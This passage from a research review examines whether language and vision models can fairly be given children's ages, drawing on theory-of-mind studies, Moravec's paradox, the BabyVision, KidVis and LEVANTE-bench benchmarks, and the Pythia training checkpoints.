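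On the ball story, though, most of the models beat the seven- and eight-year-olds, largely because the children did badly. They averaged 0.45 out of 1 on a test that children usually pass at four. They had to read the story on a screen, type the answer and explain it, and the explanation was worth two of the three points. Van Duijn and colleagues think these demands account for the low score. The format affected models too. Davinci-003 had completed Kosinski's sentences at the level of a nine-year-old, but it scored poorly on the ball stories when it had to answer open questions.

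The order of difficulty also differed. Children's scores fell as the stories progressed from a simple lie to a double bluff. Three of the four base models, trained only to predict text, scored below the children on most of these stories but above them on the hardest. This is a milder form of the reversed pattern in the five-item example. LEVANTE-bench, a later set of tasks for children and models, allows item-by-item comparison on skills including theory of mind.

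In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) turned 12 classic experiments from developmental psychology into text for LaMDA, a Google language model, and scored its answers from 0 to 5, where 5 meant it did as well as a child. LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral understanding, 2.91 on perception, 2.86 on theory of mind and 1.34 on working out causes. It scored 5 for always preferring a helpful character to an obstructive one, but 1.64 on keeping track of objects added and removed behind a curtain, which five-month-old infants can do.

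No single age fits this profile. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that children and models can learn much about social life from language, whereas learning about causes may require handling objects. Converting the experiments to text may also explain part of the gap, because some of the originals measured where infants looked, while LaMDA answered a written question about a scene it could not see.

### Test items in the training data

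In pilot runs, LaMDA cited the papers from which Kosoy and colleagues had taken the experiments. In one experiment, researchers ask children which objects are "blickets", a word that psychologists invented so that no child would have heard it, but that is now common in their literature. The team therefore replaced it with "zerpda" and renamed Sally and Anne as Rose and Eliza. New names prevent a model from reciting an answer word for word, but the plot is still the one in the published papers.

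Kosinski had new stories written for the same reason, and he argues that a model would need something like theory of mind to adapt a remembered solution to the controls. He also suggests that models might develop theory of mind partly through exposure to stories about mistaken people, as children seem to. This is a reasonable account of how a model could acquire the ability, but it does not justify converting a score into an age. The children who supplied the norms had not read thousands of versions of the test. They had to pass it using the same understanding of other people that they use at home and at school, so a pass is some evidence of how they behave there.

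In the first preprint, Kosinski argued that either models that pass the tests have theory of mind, or something is wrong with the tests and with decades of research on children. Ullman answers that we can trust the tests for children and still doubt them for machines, because we judge whether others have minds by more than their answers. A child has received orders of magnitude less language than a model, and there is reason to think that the two are built differently. Ullman's argument doesn't settle whether a given model has theory of mind, but it means that only evidence from models can show how strongly a pass suggests that a model has it.

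Both high and low scores can mislead. Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared models with 1,907 people on several tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs but badly on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta, did better than people on faux pas. Follow-up stories suggested that LLaMA2 tended to assume that the speaker was unaware of the offence, whether or not the story supported this, and that GPT-4 drew the right inference but tended not to commit to it. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend the approach used in animal research, where scientists rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one by one and combine evidence from many kinds of experiment.

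### Reasoning models

Models released in 2025 are much less likely to fail when a story is altered. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, Grok-4 and others on the battery from the study with Dutch schoolchildren. Because newer models might have been trained on Ullman's variants, the team wrote a new story for each of his principles. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, were consistently less sensitive to changes in the story or the prompt. De Haan and colleagues think these models find the right answer more reliably but have not acquired a new kind of theory of mind. If so, some of the failures in 2023 came from models' unreliable use of an ability they already had, as Kosinski had suggested.

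A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) gave language models a test of how much people's own knowledge distorts their judgement of what someone else believes. GPT-5 put the chance that a character would look for an object where she wrongly believed it to be at about 100 per cent in every condition, showing no sign of the distortion. The older GPT-4o put it at 43 per cent in one condition and about 77 per cent in others. An error-free result is hard to express as a child's age because the test was designed to detect an error that adults make.

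Recent studies have also moved from stories to tasks in which a model has to act on its predictions, and they usually compare models with adults. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would give someone a particular belief. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 25 percentage points more often than people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7 points below people, a difference that could be due to chance, and the older Claude 3 Haiku was 55 points below.

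Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used repeated games because a model may be able to answer questions about stories without simulating anyone's mental state. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents who reasoned at different depths, and did better than people aged 18 to 36. In another game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while a computer opponent chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people, with an average payoff of 26.6. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, far less than people, but it earned 27.8 and matched them when the researchers had it predict the opponent's move before choosing its own.

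## Vision models against young children, and Moravec's paradox

Children usually pass false-belief tests from about the age of four, but they start learning to see and move as infants. In *Mind Children* (1988), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, directly challenges the practice of describing machines by age, because a mental age of ten implies that the test-taker can also do most of what younger children do.

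### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had about a billion years to refine perception and movement, but perhaps less than 100,000 to refine abstract thought. He argued that seeing and walking look easy because people do them so well, and that people find reasoning hard because they have not yet mastered it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes and disputes this account in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He says it would predict that machines take over scientific research before they can fold clothes.

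In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) accepts part of the explanation but points out that a skill's age cannot be the only factor. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He thinks a skill is hard for machines if it is old and being better at it greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Reasoning is too recent, and skill at communicating is of little use to an animal whose companions are bad at it. Machines also learn a skill sooner if developers can train them on much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, as they can with language.

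Erdil also explains why the pattern surprises people. They judge how hard a task is by how much better the best performers are than everyone else. Mathematics looks harder than seeing or walking because some mathematicians are ten times as productive as others, while nearly everyone sees and walks about equally well. Similarly, a skill that everyone has doesn't affect how people compare on a norm-referenced test, so a machine can lack that skill without its score showing it.

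On Erdil's account, the explanation predicts that machines will acquire some skills of early childhood soon and others very late, rather than reversing the order in which children learn them. Children learn to talk early, but language is a recent skill in evolutionary terms, so he finds it unsurprising that fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots.

### BabyVision and its sample of children

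Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, tested this on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Their benchmark, BabyVision, has 388 items in four categories:

- Fine-grained discrimination, such as finding the shadow that matches a figure.
- Visual tracking, such as following one line through a tangle.
- Spatial perception, such as counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden.
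- Visual pattern recognition, such as choosing the next figure in a series of rotations.

The team chose about 100 example images after consulting textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They searched the web for similar images and dropped those that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge, which left about 4,000 candidates. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each usable image. An item entered the benchmark only if two independent experts agreed on the answer and the reasoning.

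Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model tested, averaged 49.7 per cent over three runs. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4, the best open-source model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, scored 22.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2. Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1.

The comparison with children comes from a much smaller pilot study. Chen and colleagues picked 20 items that they considered representative and gave them to 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages three, six, ten and twelve. Each group had a 45-minute class period. The benchmark has 22 subtypes across four categories, so 20 items cannot cover them all, and no child attempted the other 368 items. Gemini scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds, or about four items on a 20-item test. A different selection of items could have changed the gap considerably. For a test-taker who can do about half the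 items in a large pool, scores on random sets of 20 typically vary by about 11 points in either direction.

Chen and colleagues write that leading models consistently fail at tasks that even three-year-olds solve effortlessly, but the pilot only partly supports this. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old, but Gemini scored above the three-year-olds and about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The three-year-olds must therefore have averaged less than 80 per cent, missing more than four of the 20 items, so they did not find the tasks effortless. Some of the full benchmark is hard even for graduates, who got only 77.8 per cent on items about unfolding a cube.

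The three-year-olds may also see better than their scores suggest. The questions in the full benchmark average 26 words. Someone presumably read them aloud, but a three-year-old still has to understand the instructions and pay attention for most of a class period. Van Duijn's typed version of the Sally story made similar demands.

The claim about six-year-olds is better supported, but only for those 20 items. The 49.7 per cent figure comes from all 388 items, so it should not be compared with the children's scores.

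### KidVis

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision models have the visual abilities of a six-year-old. It has ten tasks of 50 multiple-choice questions each, including reading clocks, tracing entwined lines and counting body parts in pictures where the number is abnormal. Children aged six and seven averaged 95.32 out of 100. GPT-5 scored highest of the 20 models with 67.33, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 65.51, and most of the open-source models scored between 24 and 40.

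The children's average comes from three children, fewer than Binet had for a single year of age in his first standardisation. That is enough to show that some six- and seven-year-olds find these tasks easy, but not to estimate how well the age group does or how much it varies. The 28-point gap is probably too large to be explained by which children took part. There is much less support for the label "six-year-old", because nobody tested five- or eight-year-olds.

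Wang and colleagues combined the tasks into six abilities, and the children scored between 93.78 and 96.44 on each. GPT-5 ranged from 48.00 on tracking to 82.00 on memory, although the picture stays visible in all the tasks that count towards memory. The models as a group also did worst on tracking. No single age describes a profile this uneven, as was also the case with LaMDA's results on the developmental experiments.

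### Detail lost before the model starts to reason

Chen and colleagues conclude that current models lack basic visual skills. A low score could also mean that the model never received the detail it needed. An image encoder divides a picture into small squares and converts each into a visual token, a list of numbers that the language model processes along with the question. Wang and colleagues suggest that this division may break up continuous lines, so that a model following one line jumps to another that looks similar.

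Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ResVision*, tested the idea by changing how pictures reach the model. Their method estimates how much fine structure a picture has and resizes it accordingly before encoding, so that a detailed picture gets more tokens. A further version lets the model choose regions to enlarge and shows it each enlarged region next to the whole picture. Neither step adds anything to the scene or retrains the model. These are the BabyVision scores, in per cent, for four models newer than those in the original study:

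| Model | Picture as supplied | Resized | Resized, with enlarged regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 55.1 | 74.1 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47.2 | 70.9 | 77.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.5 | 60.1 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5 | 48.5 | 59.4 |

Enlarging the images alone added 15 to 24 points. A larger copy of the same picture can't give a model the skill of matching shapes or following lines, so a good part of the original gap was not due to missing skills. A substantial gap remains, with the best result in the table 13 points below the adults' average. The newer models may also have trained on similar puzzles, because the benchmark is public. When Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,400 similar items, its score rose from 13.1 to 17.9.

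Zhan and colleagues also examined how the Qwen model encodes striped patterns that differ only in the position of the stripes. The patterns were still distinct after the first stage of the encoder, but for fine stripes the final tokens were nearly identical, so that detail was lost before the language model could use it.

A counting test had a different result. The pictures showed between 6 and 20 objects in a row that spanned ten tokens. A simple classifier trained on the tokens recovered the right number every time. The language model was right at least 93 per cent of the time when there were fewer than ten objects, 27 per cent of the time with ten, and never with more. So the encoder had preserved the information, but the language model could not retrieve it.

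A model's prior knowledge can also override what is in the picture. Wang and colleagues report that models shown a cat with five legs often answered that it had four. A six-year-old has seen far fewer descriptions of cats and is probably more inclined to count the legs.

### Answers forced into words

Chen and colleagues favour another explanation, which they call the verbalization bottleneck. They argue that models translate a picture into language before reasoning about it and lose whatever language cannot express, such as the exact curve of an edge. In one item, three tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins. A child would trace each line with a finger, but Gemini described the routes in words ("left", "down", "along the bottom") and swapped the ends of two lines.

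To test whether having to answer in words was holding the models back, the team adapted 280 items for image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best of the three generators, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3 per cent right on average. All three scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines, where drawing should help most. Gemini, answering in words, had solved 30 per cent of the mazes.

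Chen and colleagues note that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The generators are different models, they attempted fewer items, and a maze counted as solved only if the drawn route matched the reference exactly. A generator may also understand a maze poorly for reasons unrelated to language. The result therefore does not refute the explanation, but success by the generators would have been the best evidence for it. Drawing a path requires a model to keep track of the line, which these models also could not do.

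Other evidence on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. The extra training on 1,400 items improved the small Qwen model in every category except tracking, where its score fell slightly. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training mainly encouraging longer reasoning in words, which is little help in following a line. But in the tests by Zhan and colleagues, more reasoning helped a great deal once the pictures were easier to read. Kimi-K3 scored 58.1 per cent on BabyVision at the lowest reasoning setting and 80.8 per cent at the highest. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), which introduced 1,505 visual questions about everyday scenes, found only limited benefits from extra reasoning and a large gap between models and people.

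Some developers have built models that can reason in internal visual tokens instead of words. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that these models often skipped the visual tokens on BabyVision's multiple-choice items. At least one way of disrupting the tokens did no harm to any model except Monet, whose score fell from 36.3 per cent to about 30. Most of these models gained little from a channel that bypasses language, so having one is not enough.

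Lost detail has the strongest support of the three explanations, because scores rose when researchers changed the presentation. But it cannot explain the counting failures, because the tokens in those cases contained the answer. A missing skill remains a plausible explanation, particularly for tracking.

### Which tasks researchers choose to study

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox properly. A fair test would sample all tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe. Many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers seldom discuss either kind because there is little to discover about the easy tasks and little progress on the hard ones. They concentrate on tasks that are easy only for people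 or only for machines.

This selection of tasks would produce the paradox by itself. Suppose tasks are spread evenly over the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, so that human and machine difficulty are unrelated. If researchers ignore the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other, and the correlation between human and machine difficulty is perfectly negative.

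The objection is strong against the popular version of the paradox, which says that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers and vice versa. The online essay *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* distinguishes this version from Moravec's own, which was about perception and movement. The availability heuristic is people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they recall examples, and examples of this reversal are memorable.

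The objection about task selection is weaker against Moravec's own claim. Choosing only tasks on which people and machines differ can create a negative correlation, but it does not determine which tasks are easy for people and hard for machines. Multiplying ten-digit numbers could have been easy for people and hard for machines, and outlining every cat in a photograph could have been easy for the computers of the 1950s. Erdil's account predicts which tasks will be easier for people and which for machines. He also applies it to occupations, which exist because someone pays for the work and not because AI researchers find them interesting. He expects mathematics, software engineering and much of management to be easier to automate than plumbing.

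The objection also applies only partly to BabyVision. The paper set out to study a suspected weakness, and it removed images that depended on text or cultural knowledge, with which models might have done better. But it started from children's textbooks and developmental tests, and did not use models' failures to select items.

Narayanan also argues from the history of computer vision. Vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning suddenly improved object recognition around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that improvement were established in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but researchers needed faster hardware. Vision's long evolutionary history was therefore a poor guide to when machines would acquire it. BabyVision complicates this example by showing that machines acquire different visual skills at very different times. Models that recognise objects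 well still lose track of a line where it crosses another.

Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that is easy for machines. The programs Moravec admired worked in closed domains with complete rules, such as stacking blocks, but failed in open ones, where reasoning depends on common sense. ConceptNet's difficulty with why-questions is a later example of the same problem.

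### Movement and dexterity

Moravec's claim was about movement as well as perception, but neither BabyVision nor KidVis requires a model to move anything. In Narayanan's example, a robot plays chess against grandmasters, and choosing the moves is easier for it than moving the pieces. Erdil bases his forecast for plumbers on the dexterity their work requires, and he extends it to car mechanics and surgeons. He leaves out teachers and pharmacists, who also work in person, because their jobs require little fine perception or movement.

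Narayanan considers it false comfort to assume that robotics will stay hard, because a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in object recognition. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and driverless cars now do a task that combines perception with control of movement. They are only a partial precedent, because a car just has to steer, accelerate and brake, while a one-year-old can pick up an unfamiliar object, turn it over and put it in a box.

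Neither essay compares a robot's hands with a child's, so their disagreement about dexterity rests on forecasts and analogies. Written tests cannot settle the disagreement. Kimi-K3 scored 69 per cent on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical situations, but a correct answer about how to grasp a cup does not show that a robot could grasp one.

### Inverted or merely different

The inversion is clearest when scores on different tests are compared. Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8 per cent on MMMU, a set of illustrated college-level questions from 30 subjects, but 49.7 per cent on BabyVision. The four newer models scored between 84 and 86 per cent on MMMU and between 34 and 55 per cent on BabyVision with pictures as supplied. A student who scored that well on MMMU would almost certainly do well on BabyVision. Part of the contrast reflects what MMMU measures, since Chen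 and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models could score 42.9 per cent on it without seeing any pictures.

Within BabyVision, the order of difficulty is different but not reversed. These are some of the average scores by subtype, in per cent:

| Subtype | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines observation | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 |
| Logic patterns | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| Counting 3D blocks | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
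| Views of a 3D structure | 93.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Connecting lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Finding identical figures | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
| Unfolding a cube | 77.8 | 41.7 | 37.5 |

Adults and Gemini both had trouble finding identical figures, and both did well at lines observation. Counting blocks was easy for every adult but among the hardest tasks for Gemini. Across all 22 subtypes, the two sets of scores correlate at about 0.4. The correlation would be negative if the tasks that were hardest for adults were easiest for Gemini. If both found the same tasks hard, it should be closer to the 0.97 that Thurstone found between neighbouring age groups. The estimate is rough because adults scored 100 on nine subtypes, so those nine can't be ranked by difficulty for adults. It fits Erdil's view that human and machine difficulty are weakly related, and gives little support to the popular version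 of the paradox.

The order of task difficulty also differs between models. KimiVL-A3B, a small model that scored 12.4 per cent overall, beat Gemini by 24.6 to 13.2 at connecting lines. This is what Dowe and Hernández-Orallo meant when they said that machines are not a population.

An age label therefore misleads readers in different ways, depending on what they infer from it. Models with college-level results often fail at young children's puzzles. Yet it is also wrong to assume that a model will fail at whatever children find easy, and increasingly so, since resizing the pictures was enough to raise Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from 47 to 71 per cent. Measuring how closely a model follows the order in which children find things hard requires children's results on the same items, rather than adults'. LEVANTE-bench provides these for tasks such as mental rotation and matrix reasoning.

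## Item-by-item comparison with 1,547 schoolchildren

*LEVANTE-bench* directly tests whether questions that are harder for children are also harder for machines. Its tasks and children's results come from the Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE), an international project that openly shares tests of children's learning. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to 22 vision-language models. Their subtitle is "Is Your VLM Smarter Than a 5th Grader?", but they don't assign any model a grade or an age. They compare models with children on which tasks are hard, which items within a task are hard, and which wrong answers are common.

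### The tasks, the children and the models

All six tasks are multiple choice:

| Task | What the test-taker does | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Match a word to a picture | 4 |
| Sentence understanding | Match a sentence to a picture | 4 |
| Mathematics | Identify and compare numbers, do arithmetic and fractions | 4 |
| Matrix reasoning | Complete a 3×3 grid of patterns | 4 |
| Theory of mind | Answer a question about the beliefs or feelings of people in a story | 2 to 4 |
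| Mental rotation | Tell a rotated shape from its mirror image | 2 |

The children were aged 5 to 12. Of these, 1,020 took the tasks at school in Colombia, 188 in a laboratory in Canada, and 339 at home in Germany. They gave 309,108 responses, about 200 per child.

The tests are adaptive, so a child who does well gets harder questions. A six-year-old and a twelve-year-old may therefore both get two-thirds of their questions right. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026), which uses the same vocabulary task, warns that raw averages give no information about development for this reason. Both papers use the Rasch model, or a similar model adjusted for guessing, to estimate how each child would have done on items the child never saw.

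Nineteen of the vision-language models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. They ranged from 256 million to 38 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The other three, GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, were commercial. Each model answered every English item at least ten times, with the options in a different order each time. This reduced the effect of any preference for a particular position and showed how the model's answers were distributed.

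### Which tasks are hard

For the first comparison, Tan and colleagues averaged the children's expected scores on each task and correlated these six averages with a model's six scores. The correlation was positive, and higher for larger and more accurate models.

To find out how high the correlation between models and children could reasonably be, they randomly split the children in half, correlated the two halves' task averages, and repeated this 1,000 times. Even the commercial models agreed with the children significantly less than the halves agreed with each other. Most of the gap seems to come from vocabulary, where the models did very well, and mental rotation, where they did very badly.

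All the models scored close to chance on mental rotation. In preliminary runs with smaller models, no prompt wording reliably raised scores above chance. Three models with extra training in spatial reasoning scored 59 per cent, but a model could have scored the same by favouring one answer position. Tan and colleagues point out that specialised vision networks can do mental rotation well, so the weakness isn't common to all machine vision.

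Each model's correlation is based on only six averages, and two unrelated lists of six numbers will correlate above 0.8 or below −0.8 about one time in twenty. The number of options also affects the scores, because guessing yields 50 per cent on mental rotation but 25 per cent on a four-option task. The trend towards better agreement in stronger models is more informative than any single model's correlation, though models from the same family are not independent cases.

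These results could support a separate age equivalent for each task, meaning only that the model and children of that age have the same expected total score. A single age for all six tasks would hide the difference between a strong vocabulary score and a score near chance on another task. Even the separate ages would need a better norm group. Two-thirds of the children were Colombian, and LEVANTE does not support comparisons of ability between countries because the samples and testing conditions differ too much.

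### Which items are hard

A correlation between task averages doesn't show whether children and models have difficulty with the same questions within a task. For the second comparison, Tan and colleagues correlated each item's difficulty for children with the share of runs in which a model answered it correctly. Most of the correlations were in the expected direction, with models doing better on items that were easier for children, but they were small. They were slightly higher for larger models.

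Children and models differed on some types of item. Relative to each group's own average in mathematics, children did better than models on addition and on finding a missing number, and worse on multiplication and fractions. A likely reason is that children learn fractions years after addition, whereas a language model is trained on both throughout. Models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture. In theory of mind, children found some types of question harder than others, while models did about equally well on all types. In sentence understanding, the same types of item were relatively easy or hard for both groups.

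Children also found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while models did better on the solid shapes. This difference deserves less weight, because the answers of a model that is close to guessing show little about which items are harder for it. Tan and colleagues also could not calculate a correlation in mathematics for GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because both answered every item in the analysis correctly, which left no differences in difficulty to compare.

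Studies of school and professional exams have found similarly modest correlations. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used questions whose difficulty for real students was known. They treated 21 language models as a class of students and estimated how hard each question was for the class:

| Exam | Correlation with difficulty for students | Hardest third for students: solved by at least 90% of models | Easiest third for students: failed by most models |
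|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The low figure for the medical exam is partly a ceiling effect, since at least 90 per cent of the models solved three-quarters of its questions. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* reports correlations of 0.32 and 0.33 on two exams, each with more than 3,200 questions, so the students' ranking of the questions accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the models' ranking.

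A question's school grade is also a poor guide to how hard models find it. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of 1,170 school science questions from the answers of 5,611 language models. The questions for each grade were spread fairly evenly from the easiest for models to the hardest. This fits Aristo's nearly identical scores on the fourth-grade and eighth-grade exams. However, grade is a rougher measure of difficulty for humans than students' results are, because it reflects when pupils are expected to know something, and an eighth-grade exam can include questions that most eighth-graders find easy.

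An age label accurate at this level would let someone predict which questions a system will miss, but correlations this small give little basis for doing so. For example, knowing that a model's total mathematics score matches the average eight-year-old's would not show whether it can count the apples in a picture.

### Why easy questions were not safe

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that human judgements of difficulty predicted models' errors well. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest of which, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, date from 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. For science questions, they used people's ratings of difficulty, and for the others they used features such as the number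 of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, which they checked against people's expectations. They then scored every question from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people expected to fail it. Accuracy fell for every model as expected difficulty rose, and the correlations were high except for BLOOM on addition.

This is compatible with the small correlations in LEVANTE-bench. Zhou and colleagues sorted the questions for each kind of task into 30 groups by difficulty and averaged the results in each group, which smooths out the peculiarities of single questions. Their questions also covered a much wider range, with sums of one to 100 digits and anagrams of three to 20 letters. Almost any test-taker will do better at the short sums than the 100-digit ones.

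Errors were rarer on easy questions, but they did not disappear across all five kinds of task at any level of difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60 per cent correct even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions. It came closest to an error-free range in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe how a model that can add 50-digit numbers may fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", yet succeed when the same sum is written with a plus sign.

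When participants judged whether models' answers were correct, they often missed such errors. Both the models' errors and the participants' mistakes were rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. An age or grade label could lead users to miss more errors by encouraging them to stop checking answers to questions that seem well below the system's level.

The figures from Li and colleagues suggest that this problem has become smaller for exam questions. At most 1.3 per cent of the questions that students found easiest were failed by a majority of models. That figure excludes questions that, say, 40 per cent of models failed, so a particular model could still fail more of the easy questions. But GPT-5 answered 92 to 98 per cent of all questions correctly on each exam, which leaves far less room for such errors than there was in 2023.

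### Which wrong answers are popular

Two test-takers can miss the same question for different reasons. If most children who fail a vocabulary item choose the same wrong picture, and a model chooses it too, they may share a misunderstanding. Tan and colleagues therefore compared how children's and models' answers were distributed across the options. They grouped the children by ability instead of age because stronger children are more likely to be given the harder items.

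They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a model's distribution of answers predicts the children's. It is zero when the two distributions match exactly and rises when children often choose an option that the model rarely chooses. Options that more children chose count for more.

On mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models were closest to less able children, who were often younger, and larger models were closer to more able ones. On vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model. The models hardly differed on mental rotation.

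It is tempting to conclude that a small model makes a young child's mistakes. But the measure includes correct answers, so a model can resemble weaker children simply by being wrong about as often. In the following invented example, 40 per cent of weaker children choose the right answer, 40 per cent choose one tempting wrong answer, and 10 per cent choose each of the other two. Among stronger children the figures are 90, 6, 2 and 2 per cent. These are the divergences, calculated with natural logarithms, for two models that have no tendency to fall for the tempting answer:

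| Model | Weaker children | Stronger children |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| Always right | 15.4 | 2.3 |

The guesser is closer to the weaker children, and the perfect model is closer to the stronger ones. The values for the perfect model are so high because the measure heavily penalises options that a model never chooses. Like Tan and colleagues, I added a trillionth to each share to avoid dividing by zero. With only ten runs, a model will often miss an option it would occasionally choose, which can also produce a large divergence.

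Adaptive testing should reduce the effect of accuracy, because children mostly answer questions suited to their level. Comparing only wrong answers would be a cleaner test. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared the probability that language models gave each wrong option with the share of students who chose it. The correlations were moderate, and small models matched the students about as well as large ones did, despite making more mistakes. The errors of models and students therefore do overlap somewhat, but there is less reason to think that a smaller model is like a younger pupil.

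At the level of individual items, an age label would mean that a system makes the same kinds of mistakes as children of that age. Such a system would be useful for trying out a lesson or a test on a simulated pupil. Asking a capable model to answer like a child does not achieve this. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as a weak student, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

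### What the multiple-choice format leaves out

A multiple-choice test shows whether a test-taker can recognise an answer, which may be easier than producing one. A child who picks the right picture for a word may not be able to use the word in a sentence. The format can also make a model look better or worse than it would in conversation. Davinci-003, for example, completed false-belief sentences well but did poorly on open questions.

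The format also limited which abilities Tan and colleagues could compare. *Creation and validation of the LEVANTE core tasks* describes nine tasks, including tests of executive function (the control of attention and behaviour). LEVANTE-bench uses six and leaves out mathematics items in which children place a number on a line. Its theory-of-mind task has only dozens of items. LEVANTE describes the core tasks as in development and is still refining the items, so their estimated difficulties may change.

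Prompts are another source of uncertainty. In the preliminary runs, a small Qwen model scored between 48 and 84 per cent on vocabulary, depending on how the team worded and arranged the question. Tan and colleagues used one simple prompt for the main comparison to treat the models alike, but another prompt could have given a model a different age equivalent. Asking small models to reason step by step often lowered their scores, partly because they ran out of space before answering.

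### Models partway through training

A finished model might differ from children even if it had acquired its skills in a similar order. Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for such an order in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They tested 1,232 copies across eight model sizes on four kinds of ability:

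- Number sense: whether the model represents numbers that are close together as more alike, since people take longer to compare them.
- Grammar: whether it gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one.
- Concepts: whether it treats a pigeon as a more typical bird than an ostrich, as people do.
- Fluid reasoning: whether it can complete pattern puzzles that have been turned into text.

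Most of the improvement came between 100 million and 20 billion tokens (the words and pieces of words on which a model trains), within the first 7 per cent of training. Grammar improved mainly between 250 million and 7 billion tokens, and fluid reasoning between 1 and 20 billion. Children likewise acquire much of their language before school, while their fluid reasoning keeps developing through adolescence. Shah and colleagues call this part of training a window of maximal alignment with human development.

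The evidence for a match with children is weak, however, because the study included no children's test results. Two of the four measures compare models with patterns found in people, and the other two record correct answers. Scores on grammar and fluid reasoning kept rising after the window, so it marks the period of fastest improvement more clearly than a point of closest resemblance. The two periods also overlap heavily, and Shah and colleagues describe the agreement with children's development as weak. The study therefore provides no basis in children's test results for assigning an age to a copy of Pythia saved after a billion tokens.

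*DevBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark by several of the researchers behind LEVANTE-bench, included responses from both children and adults on seven language tasks. OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, responded more like adults as its training progressed. Tan and colleagues could not repeat this analysis on LEVANTE-bench because they knew of no prominent family of vision-language models with released copies from different stages of training. They also had no access to a vision-language model that could generate answers and was trained on children's own experience.

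## Language models trained on as many words as a child hears

An age can also describe how much language a learner has received. Some researchers train language models on roughly the number of words a child hears by a certain age, then test what the models have learned. Calling such a model a "three-year-old" would describe the size of its training text, not its test scores. Even this use of age requires an estimate of how much children hear, and the estimates differ by a factor of ten.

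### How many words a child hears

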